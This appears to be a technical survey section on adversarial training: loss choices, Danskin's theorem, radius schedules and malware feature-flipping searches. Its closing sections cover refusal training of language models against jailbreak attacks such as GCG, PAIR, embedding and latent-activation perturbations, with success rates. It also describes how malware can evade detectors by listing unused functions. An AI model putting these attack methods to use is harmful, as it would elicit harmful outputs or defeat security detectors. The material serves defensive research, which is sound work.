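### Why a higher cross-entropy need not cause an error

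A search for the highest cross-entropy can miss an image that the model misclassifies. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, give an example that is easy to check with ten classes. At one perturbed image, the model gives the correct class a probability of 11%, one rival 9%, and the other eight 10% each. It classifies this image correctly, with a cross-entropy of 2.21. At another, it gives the correct class 49% and a single rival 51%, so it is wrong even though the cross-entropy is only 0.71. The search would choose the first image.

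If the cross-entropy is below ln 2, or 0.69, the correct class has more than half the probability and the model must be right. If it is above ln K, where K is the number of classes, the correct class has less than 1/K of the probability and the model must be wrong. Between those values the model can be right or wrong. With two classes this range is empty, so cross-entropy and the margin have the same maximisers. The range runs from 0.69 to 2.30 with ten classes, and from 0.69 to 5.30 with 200.

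Attacks on trained models show how much the choice of loss matters. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) ran 100-step APGD with different losses on robust WideResNets at ε = 8/255. The targeted attack runs once for each of several wrong classes.

| Dataset | Classes | Cross-entropy | DLR | Hybrid | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
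| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 70.28% | 68.23% | 67.44% | 67.29% |
| SVHN | 10 | 68.27% | 66.21% | 64.72% | 64.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 44.06% | 39.59% | 38.94% | 38.81% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 37.43% | 32.52% | 31.40% | 31.28% |

On 3% to 6% of images, the targeted attack finds errors that maximising cross-entropy misses. The gap is widest on the datasets with the most classes, as we would expect from Robey and colleagues' argument, but it also differs between SVHN and CIFAR-10, which have the same number of classes.

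The hybrid is Al-Najjar and Jelasity's own attack. Its simplest version computes the initial gradient with cross-entropy and then climbs the DLR loss. On CIFAR-10 this change lowered accuracy from 68.23% to 67.67%, whereas starting with DLR and continuing with cross-entropy left it at 69.55%. The version in the table adds a few targeted steps before the DLR phase. These steps use the class the model ranks tenth, and because the printed formula has a reversed sign, they lower that class's score relative to the correct one. They evidently serve to pick a better starting point, since they aren't meant to cause a misclassification.

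On CIFAR-10 the hybrid gets nearly all of the targeted attack's benefit in about a seventh of the time (275 seconds against 1,938). That would make it attractive for an inner loop, but Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested it only on already trained models and with ten times as many steps as training normally uses.

### BETA: one search for each wrong class

Robey and colleagues' remedy is to give the attacker and the weight update different losses. Their best targeted attack (BETA) works as follows:

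1. For each wrong class j, run a separate search that maximises the margin z_j − z_y.
2. Keep the perturbation with the largest margin.
3. Update the weights with the cross-entropy at that perturbation.

If the largest margin over all classes and all allowed perturbations is positive, the perturbation that attains it causes an error; otherwise, no allowed perturbation does. Cross-entropy still works for the weight update because, with suitable scaling, it is an upper bound on the error, so lowering it limits the error. The attacker wants to increase the error, and raising an upper bound doesn't guarantee that.

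This guarantee requires exact maximisation, which is as hard for margins as for cross-entropy. The method also needs a separate search for every wrong class. On CIFAR-10, taking ten steps for each of the nine wrong classes and then updating the weights requires 91 forward and backward passes per image, compared with 11 for ordinary ten-step PGD training. CIFAR-100 would require 991.

The table shows Robey and colleagues' results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The best checkpoint is the one that is most robust on held-out images.

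| Training search | Clean, best | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64% | 43.34% | 41.33% |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.02% | 41.44% | 41.02% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

At the best checkpoint, ten-step BETA is no more robust than ten-step PGD, though its clean accuracy is 1.7 points higher. BETA's advantage is that its robustness hardly falls by the end of training. Robey and colleagues conclude that the attacker's unsuitable loss causes robust overfitting in ordinary adversarial training.

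The experiment doesn't establish that, because BETA also uses nine times as many gradients and the experiment doesn't include a PGD model trained with the same budget. One of the baseline figures is also odd, because the last PGD checkpoint has 39.90% accuracy against a ten-step PGD attack but 42.62% against APGD, which should be the stronger attack.

As an attack on finished models, BETA with 30 steps gave accuracy figures within 0.17 points of AutoAttack's on nine leading CIFAR-10 models. Targeted APGD with 30 steps was at least as strong on all nine, so BETA's strength probably comes from trying each wrong class separately.

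### Margin losses and gradient masking

Gowal and colleagues found that margin losses make worse training examples, even if they make better attacks. They varied the search loss and the weight-update loss independently, then tested each CIFAR-10 model with a 40-step margin attack and with their stronger set of attacks, which includes a targeted one.

| Weight update | Search loss | Clean | Margin attack | Strong attacks |
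|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy | 84.85% | 53.87% | 50.80% |
| Cross-entropy | Divergence | 88.21% | 50.67% | 48.53% |
| Cross-entropy | Margin | 85.12% | 54.72% | 48.79% |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy | 83.01% | 54.19% | 52.76% |
| TRADES | Divergence | 82.74% | 53.85% | 51.91% |
| TRADES | Margin | 81.60% | 54.47% | 51.28% |

The model trained with a margin loss in the search and cross-entropy in the update looks the most robust against the margin attack, but it loses 5.9 points under the stronger attacks, compared with 3.1 for the model trained with cross-entropy throughout. Gowal and colleagues interpret the larger drop as gradient masking. With extra training images, the margin-trained model drops by 6.4 points. The TRADES update reduces the problem both with and without the extra images.

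BETA also trains on margins, but it searches for every wrong class, while Gowal and colleagues' search climbs towards whichever wrong class is closest at the time. With their search, the model could learn to direct the climb towards a class whose boundary lies outside the radius, even though another class's boundary is still inside it. This wouldn't work against BETA, because it searches for the other class too. This is a plausible way to reconcile the two results, but confirming it would require comparing both searches in the same set-up.

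BETA's figures don't rule out some masking either. The accuracy of its 20-step model falls from 49.20% against 40-step PGD to 45.27% against APGD, while the PGD-trained model's accuracy falls from 45.91% to 44.36%. But the TRADES model's accuracy falls by even more than BETA's, so a drop of this size is weak evidence of masking.

The best result without extra images came from TRADES with a cross-entropy search, which beat standard TRADES by 0.85 points. With extra images, the same combination was 0.47 points worse than standard TRADES. Using different losses for the search and the update can evidently work, but cross-entropy is a sensible default for the search.

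### Guided attacks

A loss can also change during the search. The guided adversarial margin attack (GAMA), by Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, climbs

(highest wrong-class probability) − q_y + λ‖q − p‖₂²

where λ falls steadily to zero. The extra term rewards any change from the clean prediction. Its gradient weights each class by how far its probability has already moved, so if class 2 has gained 0.10 and class 3 has gained 0.02, class 2's gradient gets five times the weight. The search therefore tends to continue towards a class that has started to rise, much as it would with momentum. By the end, only the margin is left.

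A single 100-step run of GAMA reduced the accuracy of a WideResNet trained with TRADES to 53.29%, compared with 54.18% for APGD with the DLR loss and 55.30% for APGD with cross-entropy. Sriramanan and colleagues recommend Frank-Wolfe steps for ten-step searches, which strengthened their attack when it had few steps.

GAT, a single-step training method, uses cross-entropy instead of the margin and starts from random noise. The weight-update loss always includes the extra term, but the search loss includes it only on alternate batches, for variety. The table gives accuracy against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

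| Training | ResNet-18 | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM with a random start | 43.12% | 43.14% |
| GAT, one step | 47.30% | 50.27% |
| TRADES, ten steps | 48.75% | 53.18% |
| TRADES with guided search, ten steps | 49.62% | 53.32% |

The guided loss comes with a large gain in single-step training and a small one in ten-step training. Sriramanan and colleagues argue that this is because a single step depends entirely on its first gradient, whereas a longer search can correct a poor start. But GAT also penalises differences between the clean and adversarial outputs when it updates the weights. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, a similar penalty added almost 10 points to a random start without changing the search loss. So the better search may explain only part of GAT's gain.

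### What Danskin's theorem requires

The choice of loss determines what the search is looking for. Danskin's theorem concerns what the weight update can do with the answer. Write the worst-case loss for one image as

φ(θ) = max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

Suppose S is closed and bounded, and the loss and its gradient with respect to the weights are continuous in both θ and δ. Then the slope of φ in any direction v is the largest value of v·∇θL(θ, x + δ, y) among all the perturbations that reach the maximum. If there is only one maximiser δ*, this gives

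∇φ(θ) = ∇θL(θ, x + δ*, y)

The maximising δ moves as the weights change, but the formula doesn't need a term for that movement. At a maximum, no small allowed change to δ raises the loss to first order, so the movement adds nothing to the slope.

The linear classifier from the first section provides a check. With weights (2, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, the worst perturbation moves x to (0.2, 0.3, 0.3). Holding that point fixed, the gradient of the negative margin with respect to the weights is (−0.2, −0.3, −0.3). Differentiating the exact worst case, −w·x + ε‖w‖₁, gives (−0.3 + 0.1, −0.2 − 0.1, −0.4 + 0.1), which is the same gradient. The check fails only if a weight is zero, because every perturbation of that coordinate then gives the same loss.

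Deep networks don't strictly meet these conditions. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses a more general version of the theorem to cover the non-smooth loss of ReLU networks, but that version still requires a true maximiser. A point that isn't a true maximiser can give a gradient of zero, which stops training even though the worst-case loss could still fall.

### When two maximisers disagree

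Mądry and colleagues concluded from the theorem that moving the weights against the gradient at any maximiser lowers the worst-case loss, unless that gradient is zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which such a step fails to lower the worst-case loss, even when the search is exact and however small the learning rate is.

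We can see why in a model with two weights. Suppose two perturbations tie for the highest loss, which is 1. The gradients of the loss with respect to the weights are (2, 1) at the first perturbation and (−1, 1) at the second, and both losses are linear in the weights near their current values. The search returns the first perturbation, and the update changes the weights by −0.1 × (2, 1). The loss at the first perturbation falls to 0.5, but the loss at the second rises to 1.1, so the worst-case loss increases. A smaller learning rate makes the rise smaller but doesn't remove it.

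A better direction, the steepest way down, is opposite to the shortest vector that lies between the two gradients, which here is (0, 1). Moving by −0.1 × (0, 1) lowers both losses to 0.9. Latorre and colleagues look for this direction by combining the gradients from several adversarial examples, a method they call Danskin's descent direction (DDi).

Ordinary training can recover from the mistake, however. After the bad step, the second perturbation has the highest loss, so an accurate search returns it. The next update moves the weights by −0.1 × (−1, 1), and the losses become 0.6 and 0.9, the level that DDi reached in one step instead of two. Subgradient methods normally behave this way when the loss is convex in the weights, and they converge with suitably shrinking steps even though some steps raise the loss. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states Danskin's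 theorem for the convex case, where the gradient at any maximiser is a valid subgradient.

Exact ties are also rare. If the worst-case loss changes at a bounded rate, it is differentiable at almost every setting of the weights. Near-ties are more common and can have the same effect at a normal learning rate. In the example, if the second loss started at 0.98 instead of 1, the full step would still raise the worst-case loss to 1.08, but a step a tenth as long would lower it to 0.99.

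A larger radius ε makes these conflicts more severe. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* with one weight θ, a clean input of 1 and the loss ln(1 + e^(θx)). As θ increases past 0, the worst input jumps from the lower end of the allowed range to the upper end. With ε = 0.6, the slope of the worst-case loss changes from 0.2 to 0.8 there, so decreasing θ reduces the loss at both ends. With ε = 1.2, the slope changes from −0.1 to 1.1. Decreasing θ now reduces the loss at one end but raises it at the other, so the worst-case loss is lowest at θ = 0, where the model ignores the input.

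They also looked for such jumps in real CIFAR-10 models by moving the weights a short distance in opposite directions and comparing the perturbations that PGD found. Along a random direction the perturbations stayed very similar, but along the direction of highest curvature they differed a lot. The jumps seem to occur in real models, but only along a small share of directions.

Latorre and colleagues report that with DDi, robustness on CIFAR-10 rises faster early in training and training is more stable. But they also report that PGD training still works better for networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, which most networks in this field have, and that current theory can't explain why.

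A test on text classifiers was less favourable to DDi. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, trained the language model DeBERTa to classify film reviews. Against TextFooler, an attack that replaces words, accuracy was 17.82% after ordinary training and 56.54% with DDi. But DDi also rescales each gradient to a fixed length, and adding only that rescaling to ordinary training gave 47.22%. The rescaling made the model almost 100% confident in every answer, so the attack had little signal to guide its search. Multiplying an ordinarily trained model's scores to raise its confidence gave 54.35%. When Raina and colleagues corrected the confidence before attacking, most of the apparent robustness disappeared.

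The counterexample corrects a real mistake in the theory. As yet, there is little evidence that the mistake costs much robustness in practice.

### Measuring how well the search has converged

PGD normally runs for a fixed number of steps, whatever it has achieved. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed measuring its progress with a first-order stationary condition:

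c(δ) = max over δ′ ∈ S of g·(δ′ − δ)

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at x + δ. This is the most that the loss could still rise within the perturbation set if it were linear from here on. For an ℓ∞ box it has a simple formula:

c(δ) = ε‖g‖₁ − g·δ

The value is never negative. It is zero if every pixel with a nonzero gradient is already at the edge to which its gradient points. For example, let ε = 8 and g = (4, −1, 0.1). At δ = (8, −8, 8), c is 0. At δ = (8, −8, 0), it is 40.8 − 40 = 0.8, because moving the third pixel to its edge would add 0.8 to the linear estimate. The calculation takes almost no extra computation once the gradient is available. (In optimisation, this quantity is called the Frank-Wolfe gap.)

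The value of c can be zero even when the search hasn't found the maximum. The gradient is also zero at a minimum, so a TRADES search that never left the clean image would score 0. c also depends on the gradient's length, which Wang and Zhang found to vary greatly between images. An image with a tiny gradient has a small c wherever the search stops, as happens with gradient masking.

Wang, Ma and colleagues found that accurate maximisation (a low c) makes the model more robust late in training. Early in training, highly accurate maximisation didn't help and could lower final robustness. Their method therefore stops each search when c falls below a threshold, and lowers that threshold to zero as training proceeds.

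One reason accurate maximisation helps late in training is that a small error in δ produces a limited error in the weight gradient. Early in training, the useful part of that gradient can outweigh the error, but near a good solution the useful part is smaller and the same error can dominate. The harm from accurate maximisation early in training is harder to explain by accuracy alone, since a poorly maximised example is usually also a weaker one. A half-trained model may benefit from easier examples, which is also the argument for friendly adversarial training.

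### Schedules that strengthen the attack

Starting with a small radius is a more direct way to make early examples easier. Liu and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 models trained at 8/255 moved away from their initial weights more slowly than models trained at smaller radii. They also proved that, for a linear classifier, a large enough radius makes a constant prediction optimal.

They therefore increased the radius over the first part of training, either linearly or along a cosine curve, then held it at its target. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 attacked with 100-step APGD using cross-entropy. The ensemble combines models saved at three points in a run that restarts both schedules.

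| Radius schedule | Single model | Ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 42.74% | 49.71% |
| Cosine | 43.84% | 50.29% |
| Linear | 44.31% | 50.27% |

Gradually increasing the radius added 1.1 to 1.6 points for a single model and about 0.6 for the ensemble. The ensemble added 6 or 7 points. Liu and colleagues describe the ensemble as free of computational overhead. This is true of training, but using the ensemble takes three times as many forward passes.

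They report that both schedules beat a constant radius in every case, but one of their results is an exception. On a VGG network without restarts, accuracy against APGD with the DLR loss was 41.12% with the cosine schedule and 41.35% with the constant radius, a difference well within the variation between runs.

Scheduling the radius seems to help more on harder tasks. At 8/255 it brings a modest improvement, but at 24/255, where Ding and colleagues' PGD training had failed, increasing the radius gradually produced a working model. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, Liu and colleagues found that schedules made a wider range of learning rates usable. Changing the radius also requires no extra gradients, unlike adding steps, which brought only small gains after the first few in most of the earlier comparisons on balanced data.

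### When the search and the update use different losses

BETA and TRADES with a cross-entropy search are both bi-level problems, in which the search and the update have separate objectives:

minimise F(θ, δ*(θ)), where δ*(θ) maximises G(θ, δ)

In ordinary adversarial training F and G are the same, and Danskin's theorem lets the update ignore the fact that δ* depends on the weights. With different objectives, the full gradient is

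∇θF + (∂δ*/∂θ)ᵀ ∇δF

The second term describes how a change in the weights moves the perturbation, and how that movement changes F. This term may not be zero, because changing a perturbation that maximises the margin can usually still raise the cross-entropy. BETA's training step omits the term and takes the gradient of the loss at the perturbation it has found. So although BETA gives the attacker a better objective, Danskin's theorem no longer justifies its update.

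The second term may be small in the ℓ∞ case, because a pixel firmly at the edge of the box stays there after a small change in the weights and so contributes nothing. Only pixels inside the box, or about to switch edges, can contribute.

Robey and colleagues discuss two other formulations. The first, from 2022, replaces the attacker's objective with a linear approximation, so that its solutions match the perturbations of FGSM with a random start. They argue that this formulation isn't strictly bi-level, because its solution also depends on the random start. The second, by Mianjy and Arora, gives the attacker a "reflected" cross-entropy loss and has convergence guarantees, but it focuses on two-class problems. With two classes, an exact search using ordinary cross-entropy already finds the right perturbation, so the benefit of the reflected loss must come from easier optimisation.

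### Training without a search

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) replaces the inner loop entirely with a penalty computed from the network's layers, without differentiating with respect to the input.

If the input to a ReLU layer is (2, −3), the output is (2, 0), so the layer has added a correction of (0, 3). For each ReLU layer in turn, the method takes this correction and passes it through all the later layers with their ReLUs removed. The result, φ, estimates how strongly that layer's nonlinearity affects the final scores. The training loss is then

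L(f(x), y) + λ · Σ L(f(x) + γφ, ŷ)

where f(x) is the vector of clean scores, ŷ is the class the model currently predicts, and the sum runs over the ReLU layers. The penalty is large if adding a multiple of φ to the scores would change the prediction. The name comes from the algebra behind it, which writes each ReLU as half of a reflection plus half of the identity.

The same algebra identifies a few directions in the input to which the network should be sensitive, and adversarial perturbations lie largely along them. On an ordinary MNIST network, AutoAttack succeeded on 28.01% of images at a radius of 0.1 times the length of the image. Removing those directions from the perturbations cut the success rate to 9.20%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 25.42%.

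Training with the penalty takes as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps. Johnson and Rim report that it matches three-step PGD training up to a relative radius of 0.02 and 40-step PGD training up to 0.012, and that PGD training does better beyond those points. However, most training methods would look similar at these radii, because the perturbations are so small. The ordinary network had 99.48% clean accuracy and kept 88.40% under AutoAttack at a relative radius of 0.075, so at 0.02 it would lose at most about 11 points and probably far fewer.

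Johnson and Rim tested only on MNIST and make no claim about larger images. They also acknowledge that their directions ignore the label and describe the network only close to the clean image, whereas PGD can follow the loss as it curves. A penalty of this kind can replace the search where the network is nearly linear, but there is no evidence yet that training can work without the search at the radii commonly used for CIFAR-10.

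## Binary features, text and language models

An image remains valid when a pixel changes by 2/255, but many other inputs have no in-between values. A malware detector may record only whether a program uses a certain function, as a 0 or a 1, so a gradient step from 0 to 0.02 produces an input that matches no program. Text has the same problem, because there is nothing halfway between two words. Other changes are possible but useless to an attacker. For example, deleting functions from malware might hide it from the detector but would probably stop it from working. An inner loop for such inputs has to use gradients to choose changes from one valid input to another, and it needs a rule for which changes to allow.

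### Malware as a list of functions

Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, worked with 19,000 malicious and 19,000 harmless Windows programs. They describe each program by 22,761 zeros and ones, one for each Windows function that appears anywhere in their data. The search may change a 0 to a 1 but never a 1 to a 0. A program can list a function without ever calling it, so additions shouldn't affect what the program does. For a file x with m features, the allowed set is

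S(x) = { x′ ∈ {0, 1}ᵐ : x′ⱼ = 1 wherever xⱼ = 1 }

This set has no radius, so the search can add any number of functions, and a file that already uses n of the m functions has 2^(m − n) allowed versions. With a linear detector, the exact worst case is to add every missing function whose weight lowers the malware score. For a neural network, Al-Dujaili and colleagues tried four searches of 50 steps each. Only malicious files go through the search, since people who write harmless programs have no reason to evade detection.

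### Rounding gradient steps

Two of the four searches treat the features as continuous until the end. They move every feature by 0.02 along the sign of its gradient, clip it to the range 0 to 1, and repeat this 50 times. Then they round each value to 0 or 1 and restore any function that the original file used.

*Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) describes the two usual ways of rounding. Deterministic rounding applies a fixed threshold, typically 0.5. Randomised rounding treats the value as a probability, so 0.7 becomes 1 with 70% probability.

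Fifty steps of 0.02 add up to 1, so the value for a missing function goes from 0 to 1 if its gradient is positive throughout the search and stays at 0 if its gradient is negative throughout. Deterministic and randomised rounding can therefore give different results only when the gradient changes sign. For example, if the gradient is positive for 35 steps and negative for the last 15, the value ends at 0.4. Deterministic rounding always leaves that function out, while randomised rounding adds it in 40% of searches.

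### Flipping bits directly

The other two searches move from one valid file to another. At each step they give every bit a score,

sⱼ = (1 − 2xⱼ)·gⱼ

where g is the gradient of the loss at the current version. The score estimates how much the loss would rise if that bit flipped. Bit gradient ascent flips every bit whose score is at least ‖g‖₂/√m, which is the size each entry of g would have if all were equal. Bit coordinate ascent flips only the bit with the highest score, so 50 steps add at most 50 functions. After each step, both methods restore any function that the original file used.

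For a file (0, 0, 0, 1) with gradient (0.6, 0.5, −0.2, 0.1), the scores are 0.6, 0.5, −0.2 and −0.1, and the threshold is 0.41. Bit gradient ascent adds the first two functions, and bit coordinate ascent adds only the first.

As printed, both methods can get stuck. Suppose the last entry of the gradient is −0.9 instead, so that removing the fourth function would raise the loss most. Bit coordinate ascent flips that function's bit, which scores 0.9, but the restoring step puts it back and the next step flips it again. Bit gradient ascent stalls too, because the large forbidden entry raises the threshold to 0.604, just above the first function's score. Leaving the forbidden bits out of the scores and the norm would avoid this. The code may already do so, but the results for coordinate ascent are suspiciously poor.

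All four searches start at the original file's features. The definitions allow any valid starting point, but Al-Dujaili and colleagues leave the effect of changing it to future work. The rounding methods compare the original file's loss with that of the final rounded version, and the bit-flipping methods compare it with the loss of every version they visited. Each search returns the version with the highest loss, including the original, so it can never produce an abnormal adversarial example.

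### Which search trains the best detector

The table gives evasion rates, the share of malicious test files that the detector accepts as harmless. Each row is a trained detector and each column is an attack on it. The attack in the last column comes from an earlier method by Grosse and colleagues, which raises the network's "harmless" output instead of the loss.

| Trained on | No attack | Deterministic rounding | Randomised rounding | Bit gradient ascent | Bit coordinate ascent | Grosse's attack |
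|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original files | 8.1% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 41.7% | 99.7% |
| Deterministic rounding | 6.4% | 6.4% | 21.1% | 7.3% | 27.4% | 99.2% |
| Randomised rounding | 5.7% | 7.0% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 6.8% | 35.0% |
| Bit gradient ascent | 7.6% | 39.6% | 17.8% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 68.4% |
| Bit coordinate ascent | 7.6% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 91.8% | 7.9% | 98.6% |
| Grosse's attack | 14.0% | 69.3% | 69.3% | 37.5% | 14.1% | 15.6% |

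The detector trained with randomised rounding is clearly the best, because it is the only one that never fails badly, though Grosse's attack still succeeds on a third of the files. Randomised rounding also raises the false alarm rate on harmless programs from 8.2% to 11.8%. The other detectors mostly resist the attack they trained on but fail against at least one other, much as an image model trained on FGSM can resist FGSM and little else. An obvious next step would be to run several searches and train on whichever example has the highest loss.

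Training with bit coordinate ascent barely helps. As an attack, it evades the ordinary detector on only 41.7% of files, whereas Grosse's attack, which Al-Dujaili and colleagues describe as similar, evades it on 99.7%. A search that stalls on forbidden bits would produce this pattern.

The type of rounding matters much less when attacking a finished model. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) ran the same four searches against a detector trained on Drebin, a collection of Android apps. The rounded gradient attacks worked best, with little difference between the two types of rounding. Both types also reach 99.7% in the first row of the table. Randomised rounding therefore probably helps in training because it varies the examples, not because it finds much stronger ones.

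A rough count by Al-Dujaili and colleagues supports this. They estimated how many distinct malicious feature lists each detector was trained on, as a multiple of the number of original files. The figures were 4.0 for randomised rounding, 3.5 for bit gradient ascent, 2.6 for deterministic rounding and 1.0 for bit coordinate ascent. Ranking the four detectors by their worst evasion rates gives the same order. They propose using the count to measure robustness during training. But four detectors are a small sample, and a fifth, trained on Grosse's attack, breaks the pattern, with a count of 1.6 and a worst evasion rate similar to bit gradient ascent's. The counts are also low for 150 epochs of training. If they are right, even randomised rounding mostly returned versions that the detector had already trained on.

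### Words and embeddings

A word-substitution search lists acceptable replacements for each word and looks for the combination that raises the loss most. With the original and five alternatives for each word of a 20-word sentence, there are 6²⁰ combinations, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. The list is harder to get right than the search, since words like "cold" and "chilly" are interchangeable in a weather report but not in "a cold case". Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) argue in *FreeLB* that nobody knows how to construct replacements that reliably keep the correct label without human checks.

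They get around this by perturbing embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model first converts words or parts of words. Embeddings are continuous, so ordinary gradient steps work. The perturbed values usually don't correspond to any real word, but that doesn't matter if the goal is only to train the model.

FreeLB works like this:

1. Start at a random perturbation δ of the whole sentence's embeddings.
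2. Run one forward and one backward pass, which gives the gradients for both the weights and the embeddings.
3. Add 1/K of the weight gradient to a running total.
4. Move δ by α·g/‖g‖, where g is the embedding gradient, and shrink δ to length ε if it is longer.
5. Repeat lines 2 to 4 until K rounds are done, then update the weights once with the total.

FreeLB needs K pairs of passes, while PGD training would need K + 1. Unlike free training, FreeLB keeps the weights fixed during the search, so the perturbations don't go out of date. However, its weight update averages over all the points along the way instead of using only the worst one. With K = 3, the model trains on the random start and on the points after one and two steps. FreeLB also takes a third step but doesn't use the resulting δ.

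Dropout switches off random units during training. If the units change between rounds, each step attacks a slightly different network, so Zhu and colleagues recommend keeping the same units off for all K rounds.

The aim was better accuracy on ordinary text, not protection against attackers. Adversarial training usually lowers the clean accuracy of image models, but here it raised accuracy. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, the average test score rose from 78.3 to 79.4 for BERT-base and from 88.5 to 88.8 for the stronger RoBERTa-large. The gains varied a lot by task. Across five RoBERTa runs, the median score for judging grammar rose from 67.6 to 71.1, while median accuracy on film-review sentiment rose only from 96.6% to 96.8%.

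A penalty that needs less computation may work as well as FreeLB. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a logical reasoning competition entry for which the team tried FreeLB on a small model. The ranking score was 57.53, the same as for a version with a penalty on inconsistent predictions. The team dropped FreeLB when it moved to a larger model, because of the extra passes.

### Setting a radius for embeddings

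For images, ε roughly corresponds to how visible a perturbation can be. Embeddings have no such scale, so the same ε could be tiny for one model and large for another.

In FreeLB, Zhu and colleagues use a single radius, ε, for the whole sentence. If a sentence has 16 tokens (words or word fragments), a perturbation of size ε spread evenly moves each token's embedding by ε/4, but the search can also apply the whole perturbation to one token. Earlier work by Miyato and colleagues normalised the embeddings first, which fixed their scale relative to the radius. FreeLB doesn't, and since the embeddings are learned, training could in principle weaken the attack by making them larger.

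In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) give every token its own radius, set as a fraction of the average embedding length. They use 0.05 for Mistral-7B and Llama 2 and 0.075 for Zephyr-7B. For two smaller models, the value is 0.1 in the paper's description but 0.3 in its list of settings.

An attack on embeddings can make changes that no choice of words can. Zhu and colleagues therefore call it strictly stronger than an attack on text, but that is true only if the radius is large enough to include the other words. Two embeddings of length 1 at right angles are 1.41 apart, so a radius of 0.05 covers less than 4% of that distance. Training in a small ball around each token therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to replacing tokens. The best evidence on whether the robustness carries over in practice comes from language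 models that developers train to refuse harmful requests.

### Token search with a stored pool

In refusal training, a whole answer takes the place of the label. Each example has a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. The inner loop searches for a change to the request that makes the harmful answer more likely. The weight update then makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely on the changed request. A further term trains the model on ordinary conversations to keep it useful, because without this term a model that refuses everything would score perfectly.

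The search and the update therefore have partly different objectives, as in the bi-level problems of the previous section. The search doesn't look for the change that makes the refusal least likely, so Danskin's theorem doesn't apply to that part of the update.

R2D2, from *HarmBench* (2024), searches over real tokens using an attack called GCG. GCG uses gradients to propose replacement tokens, then runs the model on several hundred candidates and keeps the best. It needs about 20 minutes per string on one A100 GPU for a model with 7 billion parameters, which is too slow for an inner loop. R2D2 instead keeps a pool of 180 attack strings throughout training. At each update, it picks eight of them at random, runs five more GCG steps on each and trains the model on the results. The search therefore continues from earlier strings, an idea *HarmBench* credits to free training. Every 50 updates,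 R2D2 resets a fifth of the pool to keep the strings varied.

In the 500 updates that *HarmBench* describes, a string that is never reset gets about 22 visits, or 111 steps, while a full GCG attack takes 500 steps. Even so, GCG succeeded against the R2D2 model on only 5.9% of requests, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. The improvement was smaller for attacks that don't resemble GCG, such as those that use another language model to rewrite the request.

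### Gradient steps on embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues replace the token search with ten gradient steps on the embeddings of the request. Their main method is CAT. A variant, CAPO, does not need ordinary conversations as training data, because its loss also keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The printed update uses the sign of the gradient, although the perturbation set is an ℓ₂ ball, where the steepest direction would be the normalised gradient.

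Xhonneux and colleagues count 165.6 million forward and backward passes for a full R2D2 run, 552,960 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT. Their claimed 299-fold reduction in computation is the ratio of R2D2 to CAPO, and the ratio for CAT would be 708. But their count assumes 2,000 updates with 32 attacked requests each, while *HarmBench* describes 500 updates with eight. On those figures R2D2 takes about 10 million passes, still about 44 times as many as CAT. The measured times also suggest that the original count is too high. At the 1,568 seconds per update that they report, 2,000 updates would take 871 GPU-hours, but R2D2 took 16 hours on eight GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours.

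Training on embeddings also improved robustness to attacks made of real text. For Zephyr-7B, GCG's success rate fell from 75% to 5%, and that of PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request, fell from 87.5% to 10%. For Mistral-7B, PAIR's success rate fell only from 90% to 77.5%. Fine-tuning without any attack left robustness about the same, so the improvement comes from the inner loop.

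Xhonneux and colleagues also found that a model's loss under embedding attacks predicts its loss under GCG, with a correlation of 0.99. But the reported p-value of 0.0075 fits a comparison of only four models, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks.

A single step may be enough. On Gemma, a model with 2 billion parameters, training with one step of length ε lowered GCG's success rate by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 for ten steps, but reduced general ability slightly more. The ten-point difference is four requests out of 40. This experiment tested the one-step model only with GCG. It should also be tested with a multi-step embedding attack, because single-step training can leave image models vulnerable to multi-step attacks.

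### Gradient steps on hidden activations

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) search for perturbations to the network's hidden activations rather than its input. They hypothesise that hidden layers represent more abstract features than the input does, so perturbing them may elicit the unwanted behaviour more directly.

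Latent adversarial training (LAT) runs PGD on the hidden activations at several layers at once. For Llama 2, these were layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. Each layer has its own ℓ₂ radius, which the experimenters chose by trying several values. The search changes only the activations that belong to the request, not those that belong to the answer. It minimises

−log P(harmful answer) − log(1 − P(refusal))

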